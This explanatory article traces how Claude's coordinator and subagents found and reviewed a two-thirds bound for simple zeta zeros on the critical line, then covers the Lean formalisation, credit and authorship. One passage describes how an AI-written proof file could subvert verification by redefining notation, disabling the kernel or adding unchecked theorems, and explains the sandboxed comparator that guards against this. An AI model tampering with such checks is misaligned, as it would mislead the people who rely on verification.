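Anthropic wrote in the announcement that subagents downloaded the 54 papers to check whether the result was already known. If 54 is the total for both sessions, as Alpöge and Furman say, that check can't have been the only purpose. One subagent, for example, used papers by Alain Connes and Caterina Consani to explain a pattern in Weil's form that the August proof doesn't use.

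## How did the agents arrive at the argument?

The coordinator launched E2 to find an upper limit on the number of zeros off the critical line, using the negative directions of Weil's form. Within an hour, E2 argued that these directions could not give such a limit. By midnight it had found that the positive directions imply that at least half of the zeros lie on the line. The coordinator expected an error and sent the claim to reviewers, who found one gap and closed it. On 4 August another subagent, E2-pairs, raised the bound to two thirds using an inequality that was not in its brief.

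### A failure that suggested a new question

The idea for E2's task came from one of the session's failed attempts. On rung 4 of the coordinator's ladder, a subagent had looked for a geometric object that would make Weil's form positive. Within half an hour it showed that any construction of the kind it was considering would work only if the Riemann hypothesis was true. To measure the obstacle, it used the explicit formula to approximate the density of the zeros from the prime powers up to a limit X. A true density is never negative, but this approximation was negative at 21% of the heights examined for X = 100 and at 38% for X = 10,000. An operator the subagent built from this approximation had between 33 and 153 negative eigenvalues.

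According to Anthropic's account from the logs, the coordinator reported this to Sumner and did nothing more with it for twelve hours. When he asked for new ideas on the evening of 3 August, it went back to the negative eigenvalues and considered counting them. It remembered a theorem that goes back to the Soviet mathematician Lev Pontryagin. In a space with κ negative directions, a self-adjoint operator (the counterpart of a symmetric matrix) has at most κ pairs of non-real eigenvalues. Off-line pairs of zeros would correspond to these pairs of eigenvalues. If the primes could be used to show that Weil's form had few negative directions, there could be only a few off-line pairs.

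The coordinator recalled this theory from its training, since the files it had read contained almost nothing about it. Some of the July notes, however, described Weil's form in terms of the signs of a finite matrix. It is unclear from the logs whether those notes prompted the idea.

In the brief, which Anthropic published with E2's transcript, the coordinator asked whether the negative directions could "REPRODUCE a positive-proportion result", and remarked that this would be a new kind of proof of Selberg's theorem. E2 therefore knew that the coordinator hoped for a theorem about the proportion of zeros on the line. Alpöge and Furman, who describe the result as a by-product, go too far when they write that the search was not directed at such proportions until the one-half claim had survived its first reviewers. But the coordinator had suggested only one way to prove such a theorem, which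 was to show that there are few negative directions.

### Why the negative directions were no use

E2 read the earlier reports for seven minutes and then wrote nothing for 32 minutes. Its first result, which corrected a guess in the brief, was that the number of negative directions of the full Weil form equals the number of distinct off-line pairs, so a double pair counts once.

The coordinator had asked E2 to measure how the number of negative directions grows with height. At 22:18, 49 minutes after its launch, E2 concluded that the number was always 0 and wrote, "There is nothing to fit". For the test functions E2 was using, the calculation from the primes agrees exactly with the sum over the zeros. If all the zeros in range are on the line, that sum contains only squares with plus signs, so it cannot be negative. A negative direction at a height where computers had already checked the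 zeros would therefore contradict those checks.

The negative eigenvalues from rung 4 belonged to a different operator. The approximate density falls below 0 only in dips about 1/log X wide. The peak of a permitted test function is too broad to fit inside a dip, so it also covers the positive density on either side.

E2's first calculation produced 33 negative eigenvalues, which seemed to contradict this, but they were numerical errors. E2 had converted its test functions to an orthonormal set, and the conversion magnified discrepancies of about one part in a million. E2 then repeated the calculation without the conversion for heights from 50 to 1,000, which contain 639 zeros. The fourth column of the table gives the number of negative eigenvalues expected if they followed the sign of the density.

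| Prime powers up to | Rows of the matrix | Heights with negative density | Negative eigenvalues expected | Negative eigenvalues found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 558 | 21% | 116 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 836 | 33% | 276 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 1,115 | 38% | 425 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 1,393 | 41% | 567 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,672 | 42% | 709 | 0 |

Even so, finding no negative directions does not limit the number of off-line pairs, because restricting Weil's form to finitely many test functions can hide negative directions. It cannot create them, so three negative directions in the matrix would prove that at least three off-line pairs exist. To be sure of detecting every pair, E2 needed at least about as many rows as there were zeros. But the only limit it could then prove on the number of negative directions was the number of rows, which is useless.

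### The turn to positive directions

At 23:48, after about 37 minutes of near-silence, E2 wrote out the whole argument for one half under the heading "THE DUAL USE OF INERTIA". Inertia here means the numbers of positive and negative directions. Restriction can also reduce the number of positive directions, which is harmless because the argument needs only a lower bound on that number.

The published transcript doesn't show why E2 turned to the positive directions at that point, because it omits the model's private reasoning and records only how long each pause lasted. The idea does appear once earlier in the transcript. At 22:31, 77 minutes before the turn, E2 wrote a script with an extra column for the fraction of eigenvalues that were "PROVABLY positive" given only the trace and the sum of squares. This is the half of the argument that uses the primes. E2 did not explain why it added the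 column.

According to notes that Claude later added to the transcript, a text search of everything E2 had read by then, apart from its brief, found no mention of Montgomery, pair correlation or Sylvester's law of inertia. E2 seems to have supplied these parts from memory.

E2 then tested the argument on known zeros and on invented ones. For 504 known zeros, all on the line, the method gave a lower bound of 220 zeros on the line. When E2 moved all the zeros off the line in pairs, the bound became negative. When it left 126 on the line and put the others in off-line pairs, the bound was −123. The bound never exceeded the true number of zeros on the line.

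E2 also tried much greater heights, using only the primes. Near heights of 10,000, 50,000 and a million, the number of positive directions it could guarantee was 76.6%, 76.2% and 75.7% of the number of zeros. The theory predicts that this percentage approaches 75% as the height increases.

In its write-up for reviewers, E2 said "maximal suspicion is warranted" and ranked the ways the proof might fail. The first was "Too strong to be new": the argument was short and used tools from the 1970s, so either someone had already published it or it contained an error that E2 could not see. E2 never went online to check. At 01:03 it returned the verdict "partial", because the task in the brief had failed and the new theorem was still only a claim.

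### The coordinator expected an error

The coordinator told Sumner, "My prior is that it's wrong." The record was about 41.7%, and mathematicians had taken some 80 years to get there from Selberg's theorem, so a jump to 50% in one night was an extraordinary claim. The coordinator also named the two places where it thought the proof was most likely to fail. Zeros outside the height range might add positive directions to the matrix, and the calculation from the primes might implicitly assume the Riemann hypothesis.

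Sumner's encouragement kept the search going, but the coordinator's doubts about the one-half claim came after E2 had made it, and it was the reviews that reduced them. Anthropic, by contrast, writes in its announcement that Claude was sceptical of its finding at first but succeeded after some encouraging prompts.

### Three blind reviews and a gap

Within ten minutes of E2's return, the coordinator launched three reviewers, A, B and C. It told them not to read one another's work and gave each a different part of the proof to attack and a plan for attacking it.

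A looked for leakage from outside the height range by trying to build a counterexample, as the coordinator had instructed. It placed hundreds of invented off-line zeros around the edges of the range and none on the line. A faulty method might have given a positive bound, implying that some zeros were on the line, but the bound was negative every time.

A did find a real gap. E2's proof converted the test functions to an orthonormal set and assumed that this hardly changed the matrix. That assumption is false. The window tapers to 0 at its ends, so some combinations of its copies are almost 0, and rescaling them to a standard size greatly magnifies errors. The same conversion had produced the 33 false eigenvalues in E2's first calculation, but E2 kept it in the proof. A proposed leaving out the conversion, since the number of positive directions does not depend on the choice of basis.

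B examined the calculation from the primes. It reduced the difficult part to Montgomery and Vaughan's inequality, which does not require the Riemann hypothesis, and noticed the same gap as A. C checked the linear algebra and found no overestimates on the Davenport–Heilbronn and Epstein functions. C also noticed that counting all the nonzero eigenvalues, not just the positive ones, shows that at least three quarters of the zeros are distinct, so at least half must be simple.

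All three concluded that the claim held. The coordinator had meant to wait for all the verdicts before launching the next round, but after the first two it read E2's proof itself, could not find a flaw in it, and went ahead.

A fourth reviewer, D, received a list of five technical gaps and two suggested repairs for the problem with the conversion. D rejected both repairs and worked out A's idea in full, with explicit error terms. The coordinator credited D with finding this simplification, and Alpöge and Furman do too, but the logs show that A proposed it.

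Another subagent had to re-prove the statement about the primes without reading E2's proof. It found two different proofs and, in the process, also refuted the false assumption about the conversion. Three subagents had now found this error separately, which is some evidence that they were checking the steps and not just approving the conclusion.

The reviewers also partly addressed E2's worry that the result was too strong to be new. E2 had named from memory the four mathematicians who proved the unconditional version of Montgomery's theorem. The reviewers found the paper and confirmed that E2's calculation from the primes was a smoothed version of its main theorem. A subagent searching the literature then asked why the four had not obtained one half. It traced the difference to Montgomery's non-negative terms, which E2 did not need, and found no earlier proof of the claim.

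The coordinator then commissioned a paper with the one-half result as its main theorem. Another reviewer, who saw only the draft, recommended accepting it after minor changes, provided the journal's editor also got an independent expert's opinion.

### "Push it to 2/3"

While the first draft was being written, Sumner asked whether the paper proved or disproved the Riemann hypothesis. The coordinator replied that it did neither, and that a proportion of zeros on the line was no evidence either way. Sumner then asked the coordinator to guess his next request. It predicted that he would want two thirds, then 100%, then the Riemann hypothesis. It said that two thirds was a reasonable problem, but that this method could not reach 100% and that the Riemann hypothesis was not a further step in the same progression. Three minutes later Sumner wrote "Push it to 2/3".

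The coordinator saw two approaches. One subagent looked for the best window, which barely improved on one half. The other, E2-pairs, had to reduce the loss from off-line pairs. A third, launched soon afterwards, tried higher powers of the eigenvalues and also failed. The coordinator told Sumner that reaching two thirds now depended entirely on E2-pairs.

The brief for E2-pairs contained many of the ideas needed for the proof. The coordinator had set out Montgomery's argument for simple zeros, which uses the fact that multiplicities are whole numbers. It saw that E2 had replaced the multiplicities with eigenvalues, which need not be whole numbers, and that this weakened the argument.

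The coordinator had even obtained two thirds by applying the inequality (x − 1)² ≥ 0 to the eigenvalues, but it had used the whole matrix, so the result was a lower bound on the number of positive directions. Cauchy–Schwarz already gave a better bound of three quarters, so the coordinator dismissed the inequality as too weak. It also judged that overlaps between zeros would make it impossible to recover what the whole numbers had provided, and recommended higher powers instead.

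E2-pairs wrote nothing for 91 minutes, then tested the coordinator's expectation that overlaps would weaken the bound. It took small models of the matrix, with a few zeros on the line and a few off-line pairs, and searched numerically for the overlaps that made the sum of squares as small as possible. With four zeros on the line and two off-line pairs, Cauchy–Schwarz allows a sum as low as 10.67, but the smallest sum it found was 12, the value without any overlap. In all 13 models, the smallest sum it found was the value without overlap, so overlaps did not weaken the bound in any of them.

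Turning this observation into a general inequality took several attempts. E2-pairs first tried formulas that assigned a separate penalty to each off-line pair, but found counterexamples to all of them by computer. It then tried a formula that treated the off-line pairs together and used only their total trace and the number of positive directions. A computer search of 400 random trials found cases of equality but no violations. A little over three hours after its launch, E2-pairs saved a five-line proof of what became the rank–trace inequality.

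Four minutes later, an infrastructure error stopped the run mid-sentence, before E2-pairs had applied the inequality to the zeros. The coordinator found the proof among its files, checked it line by line and restarted E2-pairs with a list of seven points to settle. Eleven minutes after the restart, E2-pairs had shown that at least two thirds of the zeros are distinct and on the critical line.

For both one half and two thirds, the coordinator chose a useful object and a good target but predicted the wrong method, and the subagent found one that worked by departing from its brief. A coordinator that rejected every result outside its instructions would have missed the theorem. Alpöge and Furman advise readers who try something similar to "expect the result to arrive sideways", though they call the episode a sample of one. Negative results also helped, since E2's task grew out of the failed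 construction on rung 4. The logs can't show how often such a search would succeed, or whether fewer subagents would have been enough.

### How sure were the reviewers?

The coordinator had launched two more reviewers, X and Y, when it restarted E2-pairs. Y had to prove the inequality given only its statement, and did so in under two minutes. It then tested the inequality on 100,000 random examples and several hundred designed to break it, and found no violations. The paper uses Y's version of the proof.

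X also confirmed the inequality and found a false statement in its brief. The coordinator had suggested a trace estimate for each off-line pair, but the estimate fails for some pairs near the edges of the range. The error didn't matter, because E2-pairs had already found a way to avoid using the estimate.

The two reviewers gave very different probabilities for the theorem. Y put it at 93%, assuming that the analysis behind the one-half result was correct. X was at least 99% sure of the inequality but put the whole theorem at only about 40%, because it now depended on the calculation from the primes, which X had not examined. B had examined that calculation and a subagent had proved it again, so X's figure does not reflect all the checking that had been done.

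### Handing the work to people

The coordinator ordered a major revision of the paper around the new theorem and named the rank–trace inequality. The final draft had 26 pages and was ready about 17 hours after Sumner's request for more ideas. In its records, the coordinator listed the theorem as a candidate that only other instances of itself had refereed, and it told Sumner that the next reader should be a person.

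After ten passes over the argument, the coordinator judged it "past the point where more of me looking at it adds information". Alpöge and Furman do not list the ten passes. Eight reviewers of this work appear by name in the logs, and the coordinator's own readings of the two key proofs would bring the total to ten. More reviews of the same kind could not rule out a mistake that every copy of the model was likely to make. Sumner offered to let a subagent write the covering letter, but the coordinator wrote both the letter and an explanation of the result itself. Its stated reason was that it knew the work better than a subagent would from the files.

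The draft still left out part of what the inequality could prove. E2-pairs had considered simple zeros, but its bound guaranteed only one third, so the draft kept the earlier figures of one half for simple zeros on the line and three quarters for distinct zeros.

Soon after the draft began to circulate, other instances of Claude acting as referees noticed a way to regroup the multiple zeros that gives two thirds and five sixths. Several others checked the change before it went into the paper.

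## How was the proof checked?

After the coordinator handed over its draft, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman of Anthropic worked through the proof, and two outside experts, Brian Conrey and Daniel Goldston, read the manuscript. Claude also wrote the whole proof in Lean so that a computer could check every step. This check is the strongest reason to accept the theorem, but it covers only the mathematics, and the known mistakes in the published versions are about who had proved what before.

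### The human readers

Alpöge and Furman read the argument in detail, checked it independently, shortened it and compared it with the earlier work on Montgomery's method. According to the 11 August version of the paper, they also re-derived the argument themselves. Unnamed colleagues at Anthropic carried out further reviews.

In the paper of 10 August, which the mathematicians Alpöge and Furman later rewrote, Claude described both the verification and any remaining errors as its own. Alpöge and Furman took responsibility for errors in the version dated 11 August, and stated on 21 August that they had verified the proof. Anthropic had already written in its announcement that they had "studied and validated" the paper, so the new wording probably changed who was accountable and doesn't necessarily mean that they did more checking in between.

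Unlike these readers, Conrey and Goldston did not work for the company announcing the result, and they were unusually well placed to find a mistake. In 1989, Conrey had set the record for the proportion of zeros proved to lie on the line. With Ghosh and Gonek, he had shown that five sixths of the zeros are distinct if the Riemann hypothesis holds. Goldston and Suriajaya had posed the question that Claude's theorem answered.

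Little is public about what the two experts, Conrey and Goldston, concluded. Anthropic thanks them for examining the paper "on short notice", and Alpöge and Furman thank them for a careful reading and for comments. Neither acknowledgment includes their comments or their judgment of whether the proof is correct. It is unclear which draft they read. Claude finished its draft on 4 August and the paper included thanks to them by 10 August, so they had at most six days. There is only indirect evidence that neither raised a serious objection, since Anthropic would probably not have gone ahead if one had.

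Six days is plausibly enough time for an expert to go through the August proof, which takes about 14 pages in its shorter version and uses mostly standard tools. Andrew Wiles's published proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 129 pages. In a later post about that theorem, Anthropic recalls that Wiles presented his proof in June 1993 and that several mathematicians spent two months checking it before one of them asked the question that exposed a critical gap. Experts can also miss mistakes, which the Lean version helps to catch.

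### What does the formal theorem state?

A formal statement is a theorem written in a language that leaves nothing for the reader to interpret. A mathematician writing a paper can use the phrase "the simple zeros up to height T" and rely on readers to know what it means, but in Lean each term needs a definition, and each definition builds on others, down to the basic rules of the language.

The definitions for the August theorem are short. They start from riemannZeta, the zeta function in Mathlib, which is Lean's standard library of mathematics:

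- A nontrivial zero is a complex number at which riemannZeta is 0 and whose real part is greater than 0 and less than 1.
- Its multiplicity is the order to which riemannZeta vanishes there.
- Ncount adds up the multiplicities of all the nontrivial zeros in a range of heights.
- N0simple counts the zeros in that range with real part exactly 1/2 and multiplicity 1.

With some technical annotations left out, the main theorem is

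∀ ε > 0, ∃ T₀, ∀ T ≥ T₀, (2/3 − ε) × Ncount(T, 2T) ≤ N0simple(T, 2T)

The symbol ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is". The line means that for every ε greater than 0, there is a height T₀ such that, for every T from T₀ upwards, at least a fraction 2/3 − ε of the zeros with heights above T and up to 2T, counted with multiplicity, are simple and lie on the critical line. This is the theorem in the paper, and a companion version covers the heights from 0 to T.

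Claude used Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, riemannZeta, instead of writing its own. Loeffler and Stoll formalised zeta and related functions in Lean, and they proved the functional equation there by following one of Riemann's own two proofs. Readers who trust that work don't have to check that riemannZeta really is the zeta function.

### What did the computer check?

Lean accepts a proof only after its kernel, a comparatively small program, has checked every step against the rules of logic. The result of this check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how plausible it looks.

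Eric Easley, another Anthropic employee, coordinated the work, and Claude wrote the Lean code. Claude started with the linear algebra, including the rank–trace inequality, and finished that part before the mathematicians received the argument. It had finished the rest by the announcement on 10 August.

A formal proof can look complete while assuming a difficult step, so that the theorem becomes "if the explicit formula holds, then two thirds of the zeros are on the line". The August theorem has no such assumptions. The code includes proofs of Weil's explicit formula, the formula for the number of zeros, and the inequality of Montgomery and Vaughan. Claude adapted several supporting results from PrimeNumberTheoremAnd, a community project, and had to add von Neumann's trace inequality and Sylvester's law of inertia for the kind of matrix used in the proof, because Mathlib lacked them.

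Another way is to write "sorry", a placeholder that makes Lean accept a statement without a proof. People use it while they are still working on a proof. A finished proof can't contain any, because a single "sorry" could stand in for the only hard step.

One could also declare the missing step as a new axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Lean has a command that lists every axiom on which a theorem depends, directly or through other theorems, and it also exposes any sorry. For the August theorems it returns only three, which are standard in Mathlib:

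- propext treats two statements as equal if each implies the other.
- Classical.choice lets a proof pick an element from any collection that isn't empty.
- Quot.sound lets a proof treat equivalent objects as equal, as when 1/2 and 2/4 count as the same number.

None of the three is about the zeta function or the primes. Claude's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem relies on them too.

Before releasing the paper, Claude also ran 31 checks in SymPy, a program for algebra and calculus. The checks confirmed constants such as the 4/3, but not the estimates showing that the errors become negligible for large T. The Lean proof has to cover both, since the theorem would not follow without the estimates.

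The Lean proof does not follow the printed one line by line, however. For the bound on distinct zeros, Claude used another form of the rank–trace inequality, which leads to

6 tr G − ‖G‖² − 3N ≤ 2 × (number of distinct zeros)

apart from negligible errors. The trace is N and ‖G‖² is 4/3 × N, so the left side is 5/3 × N and at least five sixths of the zeros are distinct. The computer check therefore guarantees this theorem, but not each line of the paper's own derivation of it.

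Two other arguments now independently confirm the two-thirds bound. Lamzouri has published a different proof, and the bound also follows from the November proof combined with Montgomery's 1973 argument.

### Why use a second tool?

Lean is a full programming language, so a proof file can contain code that interferes with the check. Such code can change what notation means, so that a theorem looks right but states something else. It can also switch off the kernel for some steps, or add a theorem that the kernel never checked. This is a particular concern when an AI system writes far more code than anyone will read.

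A program called the comparator guards against this. According to Lean's documentation, *Comparator*, the program takes two files. The challenge file states the theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof, and the solution file states the same theorem with a proof. The comparator processes each file in a sandbox, a restricted environment from which a program should not be able to tamper with anything else. It then checks that the two statements match, as do all the definitions they use, and that the proof depends only on permitted axioms. Finally, it runs the entire solution through the kernel again.

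The August proof passes the comparator, which the organisation that develops Lean built for the AIMO competitions, where AI systems solve mathematical problems. For the comparator, the repository includes a short challenge file that restates the main theorems using only Mathlib. A sceptical reader can study that file and leave the computer to check the proof.

The check still depends on some assumptions, which Lean lists. They include a working sandbox, a correct kernel and a trustworthy challenge file. An optional second kernel, written separately, reduces the risk from a faulty one, because a false proof would then have to pass both. There is no similar option for the challenge file, which in this case came from Anthropic, like the proof, so someone has to read it.

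### Does the statement mean what it seems to mean?

A computer can verify a proof even if the formal statement differs from what its author meant. Lean's conventions can cause such a mismatch. For example, Lean requires every sum to have a value, so the kind of sum that defines Ncount is 0 by convention if infinitely many of its terms are nonzero. If there were infinitely many zeros between heights T and 2T, Ncount would be 0, and the theorem would be trivially true and contain no information about the critical line.

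Zeta has only finitely many zeros in any bounded part of the strip, so the definitions count what they appear to count. Mathlib assigns a value to riemannZeta at 1, where the zeta function is undefined, but the definition of a nontrivial zero excludes that point. A number theorist who knows Lean can check these definitions in an afternoon, which is far less work than checking the proof.

### Was the result new, and who deserved credit?

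Lean's check doesn't show whether a theorem is new, so Anthropic relied on the subagents' literature searches and the human readers' knowledge to judge novelty. Nobody has since produced an earlier proof.

The history in the paper was less reliable. A subagent credited the unconditional value of Montgomery's total to Baluyot and colleagues, and Anthropic's original announcement named only them, but Aryan had first proved the case that the argument needs. Claude's paper of 10 August mentioned Aryan in passing. The next version gave him priority, and the announcement now names him first.

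Other errors remain in the version of 21 August, which gives the wrong previous records for simple zeros on the line and for distinct zeros. These errors don't affect the proof. Two Anthropic mathematicians missed them, and apparently so did two leading specialists who had little time.

A formal proof also does not explain why a theorem is true. Anthropic says in its post on Fermat's Last Theorem that such proofs should not replace explanations that people can understand.

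### Which results lie outside the Lean proof?

The paper contains more than its main theorems, and the computer did not check all of it.

| Result | Checked by Lean's kernel? |
|---|---|
| Two thirds simple and on the line, five sixths distinct | Yes |
| The improved constants, 0.6725 and 0.8362 | Yes |
| The same bounds for each primitive Dirichlet L-function | Yes |
| The bounds for zeros of ξ′ | Yes |
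| The ceiling of about 68.2% for the method | In part |
| The average of 81.1% over a family of L-functions | No |

The ceiling depends on a mix of hypothetical arrangements of zeros whose pair totals closely match those of zeta. A program outside the kernel computed lower and upper limits for each of these totals. It used interval arithmetic, which tracks such limits through every calculation so that rounding errors don't go unnoticed. If the limits are correct, the kernel has confirmed the 255 inequalities showing that the totals match, and the estimate that covers the values in between. Alpöge and Furman carry out the last step, an average over the mix, on paper.

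A programming error is more likely here than in the main theorem. Knausgård's separate calculation gave almost the same ceiling, which makes a serious error unlikely. An error would change only the estimate of how far the method can go, because the proof of the two-thirds result doesn't use the ceiling.

The 81.1% figure for the family of L-functions is harder to check because the calculation of the averages behind it is unpublished. Easley and a collaborator, Schrittwieser, computed the averages, and Alpöge and Furman report that independent derivations agree with them. A reader who wants to check the figure still has to reconstruct the calculation.

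### The versions of the paper

Three versions appeared within two weeks.

| Date on the paper | Byline | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 August | Claude | First version, about 35 pages, with numerical examples and an account of the discovery |
| 11 August | Claude, Anthropic | About 17 pages, with a shorter proof and credit to Aryan; the title now mentions simple zeros |
| 21 August | Alpöge and Furman | Posted on arXiv, a public server for research papers; a new account of the discovery and the average over L-functions |

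Anthropic added an updated paper to its announcement on 13 August, presumably the version dated 11 August. Anthropic attributes the revision to Claude, but Alpöge and Furman write that they condensed the argument themselves. Both may be true if they and Claude worked on the text together. The second version had left out the account of how Claude found the proof. The third restored it, partly because mathematicians who had read the paper asked for openness about the discovery.

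All three versions refer to the same release of the Lean code, so the rewriting did not change what the computer had checked.

The version of 21 August doesn't name a journal, and neither its authors nor Anthropic has announced a submission or an acceptance. Journal referees would have little reason to doubt the main theorem, but they could still correct the account of earlier records and ask for the missing details of the 81.1% figure.

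## How much did people contribute, and who is credited?

According to the records Anthropic has published, no person supplied a step of the argument Claude found. But earlier papers provided the calculation from the primes and the question to answer. Jarred Sumner asked for the search and kept it going, and Alpöge and Furman later checked the proof and rewrote the paper. Mathematicians disagree about how to credit such work. Within two weeks, the named author changed from Claude to Alpöge and Furman.

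### What Sumner contributed

In Anthropic's account from the logs, Claude describes Sumner's part in the later stages as "thin in content and decisive in direction".

This description seems fair. Sumner is not a mathematician, and none of the three starting points he suggested on the first day produced a new result. Two involved the Lee–Yang theorem, a result from statistical physics that the zeros of certain functions lie on a circle. Subagents concluded that neither could work, and the third only reproduced known results.

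His requests for more work had a larger effect. E2's task came from his request for new ideas, and he also asked for the improvement from one half to two thirds. But the coordinator had already guessed that he would ask for two thirds, so it is unclear whether the coordinator would have continued without him.

Even the vaguest prompt affected the paper's content. After the coordinator had launched E2-pairs, Sumner wrote "Keep going", and the coordinator started three more subagents. Two of them, one working on Dirichlet L-functions and the other on higher powers of the eigenvalues, produced material for the paper.

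### Did the encouragement help?

Anthropic writes in its announcement that Sumner's encouragement "seems to have helped" Claude overcome its initial doubt that it could make progress. It adds in a footnote that a prompt with similar encouragement helped Claude disprove the Jacobian conjecture, the claim that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse whenever its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant.

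Two successes are weak evidence that encouragement helps. If staff encourage Claude in every attempt, every success will follow encouragement, even if encouragement has no effect. Anthropic does not report any runs without encouragement or say how many other problems its staff tried. A proper test would give the same model the same problem many times, encouraging it in half of the runs and neutrally asking it to continue in the other half.

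Comparing the July and August sessions does not settle the matter either, because Claude also organised its agents differently in August, which alone could explain the better result. Anthropic also says that Sumner sent encouragement "throughout this process", which suggests that Claude received some in July too, when it found nothing.

Neither E2 nor E2-pairs saw Sumner's messages, so his encouragement could have affected the August proof only through what the coordinator launched and how it wrote the briefs.

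Alpöge and Furman make a narrower claim, tentatively, because they have only one case. They write that encouragement "licensed breadth" but was no substitute for verification. Breadth did matter here. Sumner told the coordinator to try every rung, so it launched an attempt on rung 4, and E2's task grew out of that failed attempt. But Sumner was telling it to do more work, and a plain instruction might have done just as well without any talk of self-belief. The logs therefore support the view that persistence helped, but provide little evidence about the effect of praise.

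### The coordinator as supervisor

In August the coordinator chose the problem and suggested a method, as a supervisor often does for a doctoral student. The coordinator isn't a person, so this work doesn't count as a human contribution. Claude describes the coordinator's briefs as research memos, with a target, a template, conjectures to prove and a forecast of the outcome.

The brief on improving the window already contained much of the derivation. It gave the quantity to minimise, the differential equation for the best window, and the guess that the solution was a cosine. The coordinator had also written down the constant 0.6725 from memory, with a question mark, before any subagent looked it up.

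The coordinator worked out for E2-pairs that replacing the 3/4 in E2's calculation with 5/6 would be enough to reach two thirds, since 2 × 5/6 − 1 = 2/3. Montgomery's whole-number argument suggests the value 5/6. E2-pairs supplied the rank–trace inequality and von Neumann's trace inequality, which were not in the brief.

The coordinator also made mistakes when it assigned credit among the copies of itself. It credited reviewer Y with simplifying the last step from the inequality to the theorem, but E2-pairs had written that simplification a quarter of an hour before Y first read it. It also credited reviewer D with the repair that A had made. Both mistakes were visible only in the logs.

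The evidence for this division of labour is largely Claude's own account. Anthropic states that no person wrote or edited any of the text. It has published the full transcript of E2's run, but not of the whole session. Alpöge and Furman offer to supply the session transcript on request, with internal identifiers removed.

### What did the mathematicians add?

Alpöge and Furman checked and shortened the proof. They also wrote the five-page note for experts, *67% of the zeroes are on the line*, which proves the 67.25% bound for distinct zeros on the line without requiring them to be simple.

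The note contains a different proof of the rank–trace inequality that doesn't use von Neumann's inequality. Rotating the eigenvectors of Q relative to those of P, while keeping the eigenvalues of both fixed, doesn't change the traces, the rank of P or the number of positive eigenvalues of Q. Only ‖P + Q‖² changes, so it is enough to prove the inequality for the rotation that minimizes it.

At that rotation PQ = QP, which means that the two matrices have a common set of perpendicular eigenvectors. Along each of them, P has an eigenvalue x, which is never negative, and Q has an eigenvalue y. There are three cases:

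- If y is positive, then (x + y)² ≥ 4(x + y) − 4 ≥ 2x + 4y − 4.
- If y is not positive but x is, then (x + y)² ≥ 2(x + y) − 1 ≥ 2x + 4y − 1.
- If x is 0 and y is not positive, then y² ≥ 0 ≥ 4y.

Summing these over all the eigenvectors gives the rank–trace inequality. The −4 occurs once for each positive eigenvalue of Q, and the −1 occurs at most as many times as the rank of P. Alpöge and Furman include this proof in the paper as a remark. The proof makes the inequality easier to understand but does not strengthen the theorem.

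### A new idea or a combination of old ones?

Two mathematicians outside Anthropic gave Scientific American their opinions of the result within days. In *No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math*, Howlett quotes James Maynard of the University of Oxford, who said the problem needed "a new real idea" and that Claude's result seemed to provide one. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology saw the result as further evidence that AI can do interesting mathematical research, not just solve the specific problems people give it.

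Anthropic sounds more modest in its announcement, which says that Claude found the bound by combining work by Baluyot and colleagues with work by Bombieri. Goldston and Suriajaya had also stated in print which step was missing. The table shows where the main parts of the proof came from.

| Part of the proof | Origin |
|---|---|
| The value 4/3 from the primes | Montgomery, then Aryan without the Riemann hypothesis |
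| Off-line pairs as negative directions of a finite form | Bombieri |
| Removing the hypothesis as an open question | Goldston and Suriajaya |
| Using positive directions together with the 4/3 | E2 |
| The rank–trace inequality | E2-pairs, using von Neumann's inequality |
| Separating simple zeros from multiple ones | Claude as referee, adapting a device of Conrey, Ghosh and Gonek |
| The cosine window | Montgomery and Taylor |

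The table supports the view that the proof is a combination, since most of its parts are old and the new ones are short. Claude had also learned much of the earlier work in training. For example, E2 recalled Montgomery and Vaughan's inequality.

But even with E2's turn to positive directions, the old parts together gave only one half. Going beyond that to two thirds required a new inequality.

Goldston and Suriajaya had identified a missing step, which was to discard the pairs of zeros at different heights. Claude's August proof keeps all the pairs and reaches the same conclusion by bounding the rank of a matrix, an approach Goldston and Suriajaya do not suggest in their papers. This is a good reason to accept Maynard's judgment that the proof contains a new idea, even if the idea takes only a few lines to prove.

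The subagent that wrote the 4 August draft cautioned against overstating how closely the draft matched their question. They had asked about both simple zeros and zeros on the line, and the draft did not yet reach two thirds for simple zeros.

Sutherland's point depends on who chose the problem. Sumner asked for the Riemann hypothesis, and the coordinator brought up the proportion of zeros on the line in E2's brief. The result of one half therefore fits Sutherland's description well. The step to two thirds fits it less well, because Sumner asked for that number and a literature search had by then found the published question.

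Youness Lamzouri, who later found a different proof, raises another concern in Live Science's *This is what happened with Claude and me*. He compares Claude to big machines that pull a treasure out of an archaeological site. He says people would dig more carefully, because they want to understand how it came to be buried there. This objection can apply even to a proof that contains a new idea, since such a proof may not explain why the theorem is true.

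### Credit for earlier work

Maynard also praised Anthropic's announcement for its restraint and for "giving due credit to various previous works". Howlett's article appeared on 12 August, the day before Anthropic first updated the announcement, so Maynard had probably read the version that did not mention Aryan.

In the acknowledgments of the 10 August paper, which Alpöge and Furman later rewrote, Claude thanked Baluyot and colleagues for supplying "every analytic ingredient the argument uses". This credit was too generous to them and unfair to Aryan, whose priority the later versions acknowledge.

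So Maynard was right about the general tone, since Anthropic said from the start that the result drew heavily on earlier research. But the slip is an example of a problem mathematicians had already raised. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, dated 2 June 2026 and endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, warns that AI models often fail to properly cite the human work they draw on, and that this undermines the traditional system of attribution.

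### Who is the author?

The first version of the paper listed Claude as the only author. According to a footnote, the argument and its verification were Claude's, Sumner posed the problem and guided the investigation, and Alpöge and Furman took responsibility for communicating the result. Claude called this "an unusual authorship" in the introduction.

The arXiv version names Alpöge and Furman as the authors, and a note on the first page says that Claude discovered and wrote the mathematical argument. They do not explain the change. A likely reason is that arXiv has told authors since 2023 not to list generative AI tools as authors.

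The rewriting left contradictions about authorship. The introduction still contains the sentence "The author of this paper is a large language model developed by Anthropic", although the two authors listed under the title are people. The acknowledgments call Sumner "in every meaningful sense the paper's human co-author", but his name has never appeared in the byline.

Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which treats it as a basic value of mathematics that specific authors take credit for a result and responsibility for its correctness. The declaration says that both "continue to belong to humans" and should not go to automated systems. *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, discussed this rule on 24 November.
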